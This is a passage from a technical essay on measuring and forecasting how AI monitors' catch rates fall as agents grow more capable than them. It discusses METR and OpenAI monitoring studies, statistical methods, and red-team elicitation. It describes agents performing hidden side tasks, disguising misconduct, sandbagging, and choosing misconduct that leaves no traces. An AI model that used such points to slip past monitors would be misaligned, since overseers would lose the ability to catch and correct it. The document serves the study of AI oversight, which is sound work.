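In the bell-curve example, *R* is about 3.75, so a two-point error in the false positive rate shifts the catch rate by about 7.5 points.

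| Innocent runs | Misconduct runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | ±17 points |
| 120 | 400 | ±15 points |
| 480 | 100 | ±12 points |

Ignoring the threshold's uncertainty would give a margin of ±10 points for the top row. Collecting four times as many innocent runs narrows the true margin by about a third, but collecting four times as many misconduct runs hardly narrows it. Estimating the false positive rate to within ±1 percentage point would take about 1,800 innocent runs.

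METR calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which doesn't assume a bell curve. For each pair of models, METR randomly resampled its innocent runs and its side-task runs separately, allowing repeats, then reset the threshold and recalculated the percent uncaught. Repeating this many times gives a range of plausible results. Ranges as wide as METR's worst, about 50 points, are likely when many misconduct runs score close to the threshold, because a small shift in the threshold then changes the verdict on many of them.

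As METR notes, the bootstrap behind these intervals doesn't directly account for the choice of side tasks, and another nine might have given different results. Suppose a monitor reads ten runs of each of nine side tasks, and catches 95% of the runs on six tasks and 20% on the other three, for an average of 70%. Treating the 90 runs as independent gives a margin of error of about ±9 points, but treating the nine tasks as a sample of all possible side tasks gives ±29. The main tasks were also less varied than you'd expect from their number, since three of the six were versions of the same exercise at different levels of difficulty.

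The slope of a degradation curve depends on differences between pairs. If every pair faces the same tasks, an unusually easy set of side tasks raises all the catch rates together and may barely change the slope. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole tasks, using the same resampled tasks for every pair each time. This requires keeping the score for every run, labelled with its agent, monitor, main task and side task.

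### METR's results and corrections

When the agents' reasoning was hidden, the percent uncaught tended to rise with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. Some of that trend could come from more capable agents completing more side tasks, so METR also published the results for completed side tasks alone.

When the monitors could see the agents' reasoning, METR had less data and the relation with the ratio was less clear. METR warns that the pattern could change significantly once GPT-3.5 Turbo can read the long transcripts in chunks. It also looked for a relation between task length and how easily monitors caught the agent, but found nothing convincing in such a small set of tasks.

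The catch rates for GPT-5 have changed twice since publication. METR calculated each rate as the share of successful side-task runs that a monitor caught, averaged across monitors.

| Version of the results for GPT-5 | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 39% | 92% | 53 points |
| After the correction of January 2026 | 30% | 88% | 58 points |
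| After the correction of July 2026 | 52% | 80% | 28 points |

The July correction halved the apparent benefit of seeing GPT-5's reasoning. The summary at the top of METR's post still gives the benefit as over 50 points, so quoting it would overstate the benefit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correction lowered the catch rate from 80% to 72% with hidden reasoning and from 85% to 78% with visible reasoning, so the benefit was small both before (5 points) and after (6 points). This may be partly because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning. The two models' figures also cover different sets of runs.

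An error of this kind can matter more than sampling noise. The change from 30% to 52% is 0.93 logits, which is equivalent to more than two doublings of the time-horizon ratio on a curve that falls by 0.4 logits per doubling. Publishing the score for every run would let other researchers recalculate the results and find such mistakes.

### OpenAI's metric

OpenAI's study of monitoring, *Monitoring Monitorability*, covers a wider range of behaviour than METR's prototype. Its tests ask how well a monitor can predict some property of what an agent did, which may be misconduct or something harmless, such as using a hint. The study scores the monitor with a single number:

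g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false positive rate).

The catch rate here is the share of positive cases, those with the property, that the monitor identifies. A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 5% of negative ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it identifies no negative cases correctly, and one that flags cases at random can score at most 0.25.

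*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about g-mean², explains why the metric is better than F1, a common score that combines the catch rate with the share of flagged cases that are correct. F1 depends on how often the agent misbehaves. With an 80% catch rate and 5% false positives, F1 is 0.86 if half the runs contain misconduct, but 0.24 if only 1% do. The monitor distinguishes the two kinds of run equally well in both cases, and g-mean² stays at 0.76. If newer agents misbehaved less often, a curve based on F1 would fall even if monitoring had not become any harder.

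The same post points out that monitors with different false positive rates can have the same g-mean². A monitor that catches 64% with no false alarms scores 0.64, and so does one that catches 80% but wrongly flags 20% of innocent runs. A published g-mean² therefore gives a point on a degradation curve only if the false positive rate is known. If that rate is fixed at 5%, the catch rate is the score divided by 0.95.

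OpenAI's 13 evaluations are of three types. In outcome-property tests, the tester can check what the agent did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task, and then whether the monitor detected it. In process tests, experts list all the ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In intervention tests, the tester changes something in the agent's task, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can identify why the answer changed. METR's experiment is closest to the outcome-property type, the type that can provide catch rates for misconduct.

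Intervention tests need an extra calculation, because an agent might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 20% of attempts without the hint and 60% with it. The total effect is 40 percentage points, so the hint accounts for about two thirds of the hinted answers, although nobody can tell which ones. OpenAI's metric uses this ratio as the share of hinted answers that a monitor should attribute to the hint.

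The total effect is estimated from 30 attempts with the hint and 30 without. If the hint does nothing and the agent gives the hinted answer half the time, the estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. OpenAI originally kept every question with an estimated effect above zero, which included about half of the questions where the hint had no real effect. The monitor's score could then drop because it failed to detect an influence that didn't exist.

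Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that this had produced a misleading result in the original paper. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run. In fact, the agent had almost stopped sandbagging, and many of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers. The researchers now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether a question has a large enough effect, and score the monitor on the other 40%. Under this rule, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, so the researchers no longer report a score for those steps.

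The split is necessary because questions that pass a noisy filter tend to do so partly by luck. Using the same attempts to select a question and estimate its effect makes the estimate too high on average. A tester would similarly bias a degradation curve by trying several side tasks, keeping the ones a monitor happened to miss, and calculating the monitor's catch rate from the same runs.

Agents that seldom misbehave also produce few cases to count. Guan and colleagues don't report a score for the other two types of test if there are fewer than three positive cases. Even a monitor that catches three out of three could have a true catch rate as low as 29%, so a degradation curve needs many more cases.

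### Thinking time and access to reasoning

OpenAI also tested how much monitors gain from more compute by having many models monitor the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking, and varying how long each monitor reasoned before judging. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models improved when they reasoned for longer. So a weak monitor can make up some of its disadvantage against a strong agent by using more compute.

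In a comparison using o4-mini, OpenAI gave the monitor only the agent's reasoning, only its actions and answer, or everything. Scores rose faster with the monitor's thinking time when it could see the reasoning. Monitoring actions and outputs alone was substantially less effective in almost every setting. A tester should therefore treat a monitor with a different thinking time or level of access as a new monitor, with its own row in the grid. A company that measured its curve with long thinking times and then shortened them in use would catch less than the curve predicted.

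The agent's thinking time also affects catch rates. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability, measured by their average score on science, mathematics and coding tests. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. So two agents with the same rating, and therefore the same gap from a given monitor, can have different catch rates. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

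After agents had finished a task, OpenAI's researchers asked them a follow-up question about the behaviour of interest and gave the monitor the new reasoning along with the old. This improved the scores, especially for agents that had reasoned only briefly at first. Showing the monitor the agent's reply without the reasoning behind it helped less.

These results may not carry over to newer agents. OpenAI found in 2025 that two large reinforcement learning runs had little effect on monitorability, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls the drop significant at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone is unlikely to explain it.

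### Baselines and wrong labels

A monitor can score well without doing what the tester thinks it is doing. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that a monitor's accuracy should always be compared with a simple baseline on cases the monitor has not seen. In one of their experiments, a monitor read agents' reasoning and correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment did not show that reading the reasoning had helped.

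The monitors did worse in Li and colleagues' other experiment, where a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether analyses of security flaws in code were correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the agent's reasoning and a reference answer. On analyses by DeepSeek-14B, it chose the right label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the three agents, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Stricter instructions made it reject almost everything. The jury's labels still agreed with the human ones slightly more than chance would produce, so it may have learned something from the transcripts. But its cut-off was badly placed, which is a reason to set thresholds from innocent runs instead of relying on a monitor's own verdicts.

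At a 5% false positive rate, random flagging would catch about 5% of side tasks, but a simple rule may catch far more. An agent that does two tasks will usually produce a longer transcript than an agent that does one. If flagging the longest transcripts caught 40% of the side tasks, a monitor that caught 45% would add very little. The tester can measure this baseline by treating transcript length as a monitor's score, with its own threshold set at 5% false positives.

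The labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's suite includes coding tasks that are meant to be impossible without cheating, so a run that passes every test counts as misconduct. If an agent finds an honest solution that the designers missed, a monitor that correctly doesn't flag the run is marked as missing misconduct. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of real cheating and flags 5% of honest solutions. If 5% of the supposed cheating by an older agent is really honest work, the measured catch rate is 76%. If a more capable agent finds honest solutions more often, and 20% of its supposed cheating is honest, the measured rate falls to 65%. The curve would then show an 11-point decline even though the monitor caught real cheating just as often. People should therefore check a sample of the supposed misconduct for every agent in the grid, especially the runs that all the monitors missed.

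## Fitting the curve and testing how far it extrapolates

Once a tester has catch rates for enough pairs, fitting a curve to them is routine. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets the goal of establishing scaling laws for the effectiveness of automated monitors. Most of the work is finding out how far beyond the tested gaps such a law stays accurate.

### One set of data, three predictions

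Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misconduct by an agent of equal capability, 80% at a gap of 0.5 and 65% at a gap of 1. The gaps are in units of Ho and colleagues' capability scale, where one unit corresponds to roughly a 40-fold difference in time horizon. In logits the three catch rates are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.62, and the best straight line through them is

logit(catch rate) = 2.19 − 1.58 × gap.

At a gap of 2 this gives −0.97, which is a catch rate of 28%. A straight line through the percentages gives 41%. If the decline stops at a gap of 1, as it might if the agents' skill at hiding reached a plateau like those in the Elo section, the catch rate at a gap of 2 is 65%.

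| Gap | Line in logits | Line in percentages | Plateau beyond 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| 1 | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 28% | 41% | 65% |

All three curves pass within two percentage points of every measurement, and more runs at the same gaps would do little to distinguish them. The two straight lines differ by about two points at a gap of 0.5, so the tester would need more than 1,500 misconduct runs there to tell them apart. No number of runs at gaps up to 1 could reveal a plateau that starts at 1. But a hundred runs at a gap of 1.5 would be enough to distinguish 46% from 65%.

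The tester should fit the line directly to the counts by logistic regression, which uses maximum likelihood as the Elo fit does, instead of first converting each catch rate to a logit. This works even for a monitor that catches 14 out of 14, and it gives more weight to pairs with more runs. With 100 misconduct runs at each of the three gaps, the fitted curve's 95% interval is 56% to 73% at a gap of 1 and 12% to 52% at a gap of 2. These intervals leave out the error in the threshold. They also assume a straight line in logits, which is why the plateau's 65% falls outside the interval at a gap of 2. The disagreement between curve shapes is as large as the interval here, so the tester should report both.

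### Whether the gap is enough

The easiest way to get data at a larger gap is to give the strongest agent's transcripts to a weaker monitor. That is a fair substitute for a stronger agent only if the catch rate depends on the gap alone, and not on how capable the two models are in absolute terms. The tester can check with the equation from the benchmark section that gives the monitor's capability *M* and the agent's capability *A* their own slopes, *b*_M and *b*_A. Rearranged to show the gap, it reads

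logit(catch rate) = *a* − *b*_A × (A − M) + (*b*_M − *b*_A) × M.

The last term disappears only if the two slopes are equal. Suppose that *b*_M is 1.0 and *b*_A is 1.6, and that a monitor catches 90% of an agent's misconduct. If the developer replaces both with models one unit more capable, the logit falls by 0.6 and the catch rate drops to 83%, even though the gap stays the same. A second upgrade of the same size lowers the catch rate to 73%, while a forecast based only on the gap would still be 90%.

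Unequal slopes also make the shortcut with weak monitors unreliable. With these values, opening a gap of one unit by weakening the monitor lowers the catch rate from 90% to 77%, while opening the same gap by strengthening the agent lowers it to 65%. If all the large gaps in the data came from weak monitors, the fitted curve would overestimate the catch rate for the next agent.

To test whether the gap alone is enough, the tester adds the monitor's capability to the regression alongside the gap and looks at its coefficient, which estimates *b*_M − *b*_A. An interval from −0.9 to 0.5 includes both zero and −0.6, so it doesn't show that the gap is enough. With so little data, it is safer to keep both slopes and accept a wider forecast.

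*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends a related comparison for studies of how the effort needed to align a model grows with its size. Researchers would measure the trend twice, once with a fixed evaluator and once with an evaluator that grows with the models. The difference shows how much of the trend comes from the evaluator falling behind. The equivalent for monitors is to test one old monitor on all the agents, then test each agent with a monitor of its own generation.

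### Misses with more than one cause

A straight line in logits means that the odds of a miss grow by the same factor with every unit of gap. There is no particular reason to expect this if misses have several causes. A monitor might miss some misconduct because it doesn't follow the technical work, and some because the agent has disguised what it did. The second kind of miss could grow faster with the gap than the first.

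Suppose the odds of a miss at gap *g* are

0.10 × e^g + 0.01 × e^(4g).

The first term counts misses from poor understanding for each catch, and the second counts misses from disguise.

| Gap | Misses from poor understanding, per 100 catches | Misses from disguise, per 100 catches | True catch rate | Line fitted to gaps 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 7 | 81% | 78% |
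| 1 | 27 | 55 | 55% | 57% |
| 2 | 74 | 2,981 | 3% | 15% |

Within the tested range the line is never wrong by more than about three points. At a gap of 2 it predicts five times the true catch rate. (In practice the rate would probably settle near the 5% that random flagging would catch.)

The error is always in the same direction, and Canale proves why for a related quantity, the alignment burden, which is the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target. Canale assumes the burden is a sum of power laws in the model's capability, one for each kind of risk. The overall slope at any point is then an average of the separate slopes, weighted by how much each risk contributes there. As capability grows, the fastest-growing risk contributes a larger share, so the average slope rises. Its rate of increase equals the weighted variance of the separate slopes, which can't be negative. A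 straight line fitted to small models therefore underestimates the burden for every model larger than those in the fit. In Canale's simulation, a fit to the smaller sizes gave an exponent of 0.91, which suggests that the burden grows more slowly than the model, but the fastest-growing of the risks that developers were correcting had an exponent of 1.15.

Canale did not study catch rates, so applying this to monitors is an inference, but the algebra is the same if the odds of a miss are a sum of exponentials in the gap. In the example above, disguise accounts for 9% of misses at a gap of zero and 67% at a gap of 1, and the local slope steepens from 1.3 to 3.0 logits per unit of gap.

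Canale also has some evidence of such a bend in real models. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as model size to the power 0.48 over the whole range, but the local exponent rose towards 1 among the larger models. The pilot covered one training method and one risk, and a replication on a second model family depended heavily on its smallest model.

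The tester can look for a bend by calculating the slope between each pair of neighbouring gaps. In the example those slopes are 1.55 and 2.46 logits per unit, so the decline is speeding up. Canale recommends reporting the last local slope next to the overall fit. Extending that slope from a gap of 1 predicts 9% at a gap of 2, which is still too high but closer than 15%. People could also read the missed runs, sort them by cause and fit a line to each cause. But disguise, the dangerous cause, is rare where monitoring still works well. Of 100 misconduct runs at a gap of zero, the monitor would miss about ten, perhaps one of them because of disguise.

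The curve can also bend the other way. Canale notes that fits to small models can overestimate the trend when some kinds of failure saturate or disappear at larger scale. Suppose half of the side tasks leave traces that no monitor in the study could overlook, such as a deleted log file, so the monitor catches all of them. On the other half, its catch rate falls from 80% at a gap of zero to 57% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. The combined rates are 90%, 78% and 65%, almost the same as in the first example, and a straight line fitted to their logits predicts 27% at a gap of 2. The true rate is 52%, because the monitor still catches every task that leaves an obvious trace.

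So it matters whether the causes compete within each run or belong to separate tasks. If disguise can defeat the monitor on any task, it eventually causes almost all the misses. If it works on only half the tasks, the catch rate can't fall below 50%, but that floor depends on which tasks the tester chose. An agent free to choose its own misconduct would have good reason to avoid the half that leaves traces, and the floor would then vanish. It is better to fit the two kinds of task separately and plan around the kind that is harder to monitor.

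### Hindcasts, resampling and the edge of the data

A hindcast shows how well a method would have worked in the past. The tester removes the most capable agents from the data, fits the curve to the rest, and compares its predictions with the measured catch rates of the agents left out. The tester has to remove every pair that includes a held-out agent, because removing random cells from the grid only tests whether the curve can fill gaps between models it was already fitted to, which is much easier. The capability ratings should also come from a fit without the held-out agents, since adding new models can change the ratings of old ones.

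In the first example, a logit line through the gaps of 0 and 0.5 predicts that the monitor catches 64% at a gap of 1, close to the 65% it actually caught. The line in percentages predicts 70%. With the two causes of misses, the logit line predicts 66% but the monitor caught only 55%, so the hindcast reveals a problem that the close fit did not. A tester could easily miss this problem with 100 misconduct runs at each gap, because sampling error alone would allow a prediction anywhere from 37% to 86%. The tester would need about 800 runs at each gap to be reasonably sure that an 11-point error was real.

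Epoch AI's study of whether AI progress had accelerated used a thorough version of this method and can serve as a template. It compared eight curve shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysts fitted each shape to an early stretch of data with at least four or five points, then used it to predict all the later points. They added the next observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. They measured errors over several periods up to 12 months ahead, but chose six months as the main test beforehand so that they couldn't pick whichever period gave the neatest answer. They then checked whether dropping a single observation changed which shape predicted best. A shape stayed on the list of best performers if it beat the overall best shape in at least 5% of those trials.

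A monitoring study will usually end up with a similar list. If two shapes do about equally well in the hindcast, the tester should publish both forecasts. Measures of fit such as the Akaike criterion, which Engels and colleagues used to help choose the number of plateaus, depend on accuracy inside the tested range, so the shape with the best score may forecast badly.

The intervals should come from resampling models, because runs by the same agent share its peculiarities. Canale notes that, across model sizes, departures from the trend occur at the level of the model, so resampling only prompts or random seeds misses them. For a grid of agents and monitors, the tester draws a new set of each, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time.

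Treating all the readings as independent can make the margin of error on the agents' slope much too small. Suppose ten agents are spread evenly over two units of capability, and each is easier or harder to catch than its capability implies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. If ten monitors each read 100 runs per agent, the margin of error is about ±0.08 when the tester treats the readings as independent, and about ±0.6 when the tester accounts for the differences between agents. With the larger margin, an estimated slope of 1.6 could mean a true slope anywhere from 1.0 to 2.2.

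Even if we knew the curve exactly, we couldn't use it to predict the exact catch rate for a new agent, because agents at the same capability gap differ. If the curve gives 65% and agents scatter around it by 0.5 logits, the new agent's rate could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. A developer deciding about one agent needs this wider range, because the interval for the curve only describes the average agent at that gap.

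Errors in the measured gap flatten the fitted slope. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 units and the measurements add errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, an ordinary regression recovers only about 80% of the slope. In the first example, it would give a slope of 1.26 instead of 1.58, and the prediction at a gap of 2 would rise from 28% to about 38%. A statistical model that treats the true gaps as unknown can correct for this if the size of the errors is known.

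Testers who publish a curve should report the largest gap observed and the number of pairs used to fit the curve. If the only data beyond a gap of 0.8 come from one poor monitor, the curve beyond that point describes only that monitor. The tester can draw the curve solid up to the last well-supported gap and dashed after it. A hindcast does not help if the red team is weak, because a weak red team distorts the held-out catch rates as much as the fitted ones.

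### How well fitted trends have predicted later models

Nobody has published a long record of forecasts for monitors, so the nearest evidence comes from forecasts of model performance on ordinary tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on whether losses in small models predict task performance in larger ones. After a suitable transformation, performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. In a monitoring study, such a change might be a new prompt for the monitor or a different set of side tasks.

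*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the literature and reports that a better metric removes some of these irregularities but not all. It also describes a more encouraging result, in which pretraining loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. That condition is hard to meet when the next agent belongs to a new generation, because companies rarely reuse the old data unchanged.

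The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the one trained with the most, and varied the gap in compute between them. Forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Within that range, the relative error levelled off at about 10%. When the models got 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of one or 100, the gap had to be within about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the errors were much larger. When the fit used only smaller models, both the forecasts and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

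Those limits apply to particular models on one benchmark, where the researchers could hold nearly everything but scale constant. But two orders of magnitude is not far in practice. By the earlier effective-compute calculation, an agent trained a year after its monitor with ten times the raw compute is already 1.8 orders of magnitude ahead. A monitoring study can look for its own limit by repeating the hindcast with more and more of the strongest agents removed and noting the distance at which the errors start to grow.

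The closest parallel to a degradation curve has extrapolated better. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) fitted success rates for over 600 attacker-target pairs as a function of the gap in benchmark scores, and the curve from one model family also held for stronger targets left out of the fit.

Forecasts of capability itself have gone wrong mainly when training methods changed. On three of Epoch AI's four measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. No hindcast on earlier models could have revealed the jump or the faster improvement. The acceleration is clear in hindsight, but several accelerating curves fit each measure about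 equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

Forecasts for the newest agents can be difficult to check. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the correlation between Anthropic's capability index and METR's time horizons to estimate a horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos. METR could not have confirmed the figure because no task in its suite at the time was that long. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) describes a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to tell whether progress had sped up.

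Uncertainty about an agent's time horizon makes a monitor's predicted catch rate uncertain. Suppose a 12-hour horizon puts an agent at a gap of 1, where the fitted curve predicts a catch rate of 65%. If the true horizon is 5 hours, the gap is 0.76 and the catch rate is 73%. If it is 66 hours, the gap is 1.46 and the catch rate is 47%, though this case is well outside the range of the data.

Benchmark trends may not describe real work. According to Naam, the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two figures for each month puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March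 and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

Two points per curve are very little evidence, and the 80% figures lie far outside both points. Still, the result suggests that Naam is right about 80% success, and that growth at 50% success is only somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. Forecasts based on benchmarks would then overestimate the gap, which is safer than underestimating it.

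### From gap to calendar time

A developer needs to know when to replace a monitor, and for that the gap has to become a date. If the agents' time horizon doubles every *D* months and the monitor stays the same, then after *t* months the gap has grown by

t × ln 2 / (3.69 × D),

where 3.69 comes from Ho and colleagues' conversion between capability and time horizon. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report, the ratio of horizons widens about tenfold in a year and the gap grows by 0.63 units. If agent and monitor start out equal, the catch rate in the first example falls from 90% to 77%.

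The developer can also work backwards from a required catch rate. A rate of at least 80% allows a gap of at most 0.51, which the agents reach in just under ten months. They reach a gap of 1, the largest in the data, after about 19 months. A gap of 2, where the three curves disagreed badly, is more than three years away at this pace. All these dates depend on a conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, so applying it to later models is also an extrapolation.

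Replacing the monitor regularly stops the gap from growing, but it may not hold the catch rate steady. With slopes of 1.0 for monitors and 1.6 for agents, upgrading both by 0.63 units a year would lower the catch rate from 90% to 86% in the first year.

The pace can also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence that it has. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. In the passages thezvi quotes, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from Anthropic's capability index is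 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose a company scheduled its monitor replacements when horizons were doubling every 7.2 months, half the current pace. The table shows how METR's range would affect that schedule.

| Pace compared with the plan | Gap after one year | Catch rate after one year | Months until the rate falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| as planned | 0.31 | 84% | 20 |
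| 1.3 times | 0.41 | 82% | 15 |
| 2 times | 0.63 | 77% | 10 |
| 3 times | 0.94 | 67% | 7 |

If progress ran at twice the planned pace, a company that kept to the original schedule would run its monitor for about ten months after the catch rate had dropped below the requirement. A rule such as "always use last year's model as the monitor" has the same weakness, because the lag stays at 12 months while the gap it represents doubles from 0.31 to 0.63. Tying replacement to the measured gap is safer.

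Applying METR's factor of two on top of the 3.6-month doubling time would count part of the speed-up twice, because that doubling time already describes recent models, some of them built during the faster period.

METR also cautions, Infobae reports, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR is still confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. A forecast of the gap based only on planned compute would therefore have missed the acceleration.

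Forecasters also underestimated the acceleration, partly because outsiders see new models late. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An earlier estimate had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. A company's internal monitors have to watch those unreleased models, so a schedule based on public releases will tend to run late.

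METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it is not confident in that assessment. If the pace doubled once more, horizons would double every 1.8 months. After a year at that pace, a monitor that started level with its agents would be 1.25 units behind, and its predicted catch rate would be 55%. The gap would exceed 1 unit in under ten months, and after that the forecast would depend on which curve the developer had chosen.

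## Correcting for red teams that fall short of the agent's ability

A degradation curve plots the catch rate against an agent's full capability, but the catch rate reflects only the ability that the red team drew out. This elicitation shortfall makes the measured catch rate too high. How badly it distorts a forecast depends on whether the shortfall is the same for every agent.

### Constant and growing shortfalls

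Let *s* be the shortfall in units of the capability scale. In the test, an agent that is really ahead of its monitor by some gap performs like one that is ahead by the gap minus *s*. If the true curve is a straight line in logits, the tester measures

logit(measured catch rate) = *a* − *b* × (gap − *s*).

The line fitted in the previous section, logit = 2.19 − 1.58 × gap, predicts a catch rate of 28% at a gap of 2. Suppose every agent in that study performed 0.3 units below its ability. Then the catch rate plotted at a gap of 1 belongs at 0.7, and every other point also moves left by 0.3. The corrected line, logit = 1.72 − 1.58 × gap, has the same slope but predicts a catch rate of 19% at a gap of 2.

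If the shortfall is instead 30% of the gap, an agent one unit ahead performs as if it were 0.7 units ahead, and an agent two units ahead performs as if it were 1.4 units ahead. The measured slope is then 70% of the true one, so the true slope is −1.58 / 0.7, or −2.26. With that slope, the catch rate at a gap of 2 is 9%.

| Gap | Measured line | Corrected for a constant shortfall of 0.3 | Corrected for a shortfall of 30% of the gap |
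|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 72% | 74% |
| 1 | 65% | 53% | 48% |
| 2 | 28% | 19% | 9% |

The growing shortfall is harder to notice because it causes no error when the agent and monitor are equally capable, so checking such pairs would not reveal it. At a gap of 1, the monitor's actual catch rate is 48%, but the tester measured 65%.

Real shortfalls could have both parts, *s* = *s*₀ + *k* × gap. If *A* and *B* are the measured intercept and slope (without its minus sign), the true values are

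*b* = *B* / (1 − *k*) and *a* = *A* − *b* × *s*₀.

The correction changes how long a monitor can stay in service. On the measured line, the maximum gap for a required catch rate of 80% is 0.51. One unit of gap is roughly a 40-fold difference in time horizon, so 0.51 units is about 2.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents that start level with the monitor reach that gap in just under ten months. Correcting for the constant shortfall lowers the maximum gap to 0.21, which agents reach in four months. Correcting for the growing shortfall lowers it to 0.36, which they reach in about seven.

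A measured slope near zero is especially hard to interpret because it could mean either that extra ability doesn't help agents avoid notice (*b* is zero) or that the red team drew out none of the extra ability (*k* is one). In Engels and colleagues' Wargames contests, models of all abilities tried roughly the same strategies, which fits either explanation.

If the tester fits separate slopes for monitors and agents, a shortfall that grows with the agent's capability lowers only the agents' slope. For example, if both true slopes are 1.6 and the red team misses 30% of each agent's extra capability, the agents' measured slope is 1.12. Monitors then seem to gain more from added capability than agents do. The tester would predict that upgrading both by one unit raises the catch rate from 90% to 94%, but it would stay at 90%.

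### Why the shortfall may grow with capability

The best measured case of a growing shortfall comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, which estimates time horizons on hacking tasks, at 80% success, under different limits on tokens per task. At the current frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend across a year of model releases was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A tester who kept to the lower limit would therefore measure only 1/1.6, or 63%, of the growth in ability. In the formula above, *k* would be about 0.38, compared with 0.3 in the example.

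AISI's explanation is that a task needs more tokens the longer a skilled person would take to do it. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones only the newest models can do. The agents in this study were solving hacking problems with checkable answers and did not have to evade a monitor. A red team's shortfall may grow at a similar rate, but this is a conjecture.

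Another possible cause is that developers don't train models for the role. METR makes this point about its side tasks, sees no strong reason to think that ordinary training produces the skill, and warns that better elicitation "may change our conclusions about the trends we observe". If each generation gets more training in coding and mathematics, its rating will rise whether or not it gets better at acting unseen. Some of the resulting lag is a real lack of skill, and it counts as a shortfall only to the extent that a red team could have removed it, for instance with a modest amount of training.

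People may also be worse at directing models more capable than themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that training on flawed examples left some of a model's ability hidden, however many examples they used. They expect the same difficulty when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples. It is reasonable to worry about this with red teams too, but the experiments used small models that people could easily outperform.

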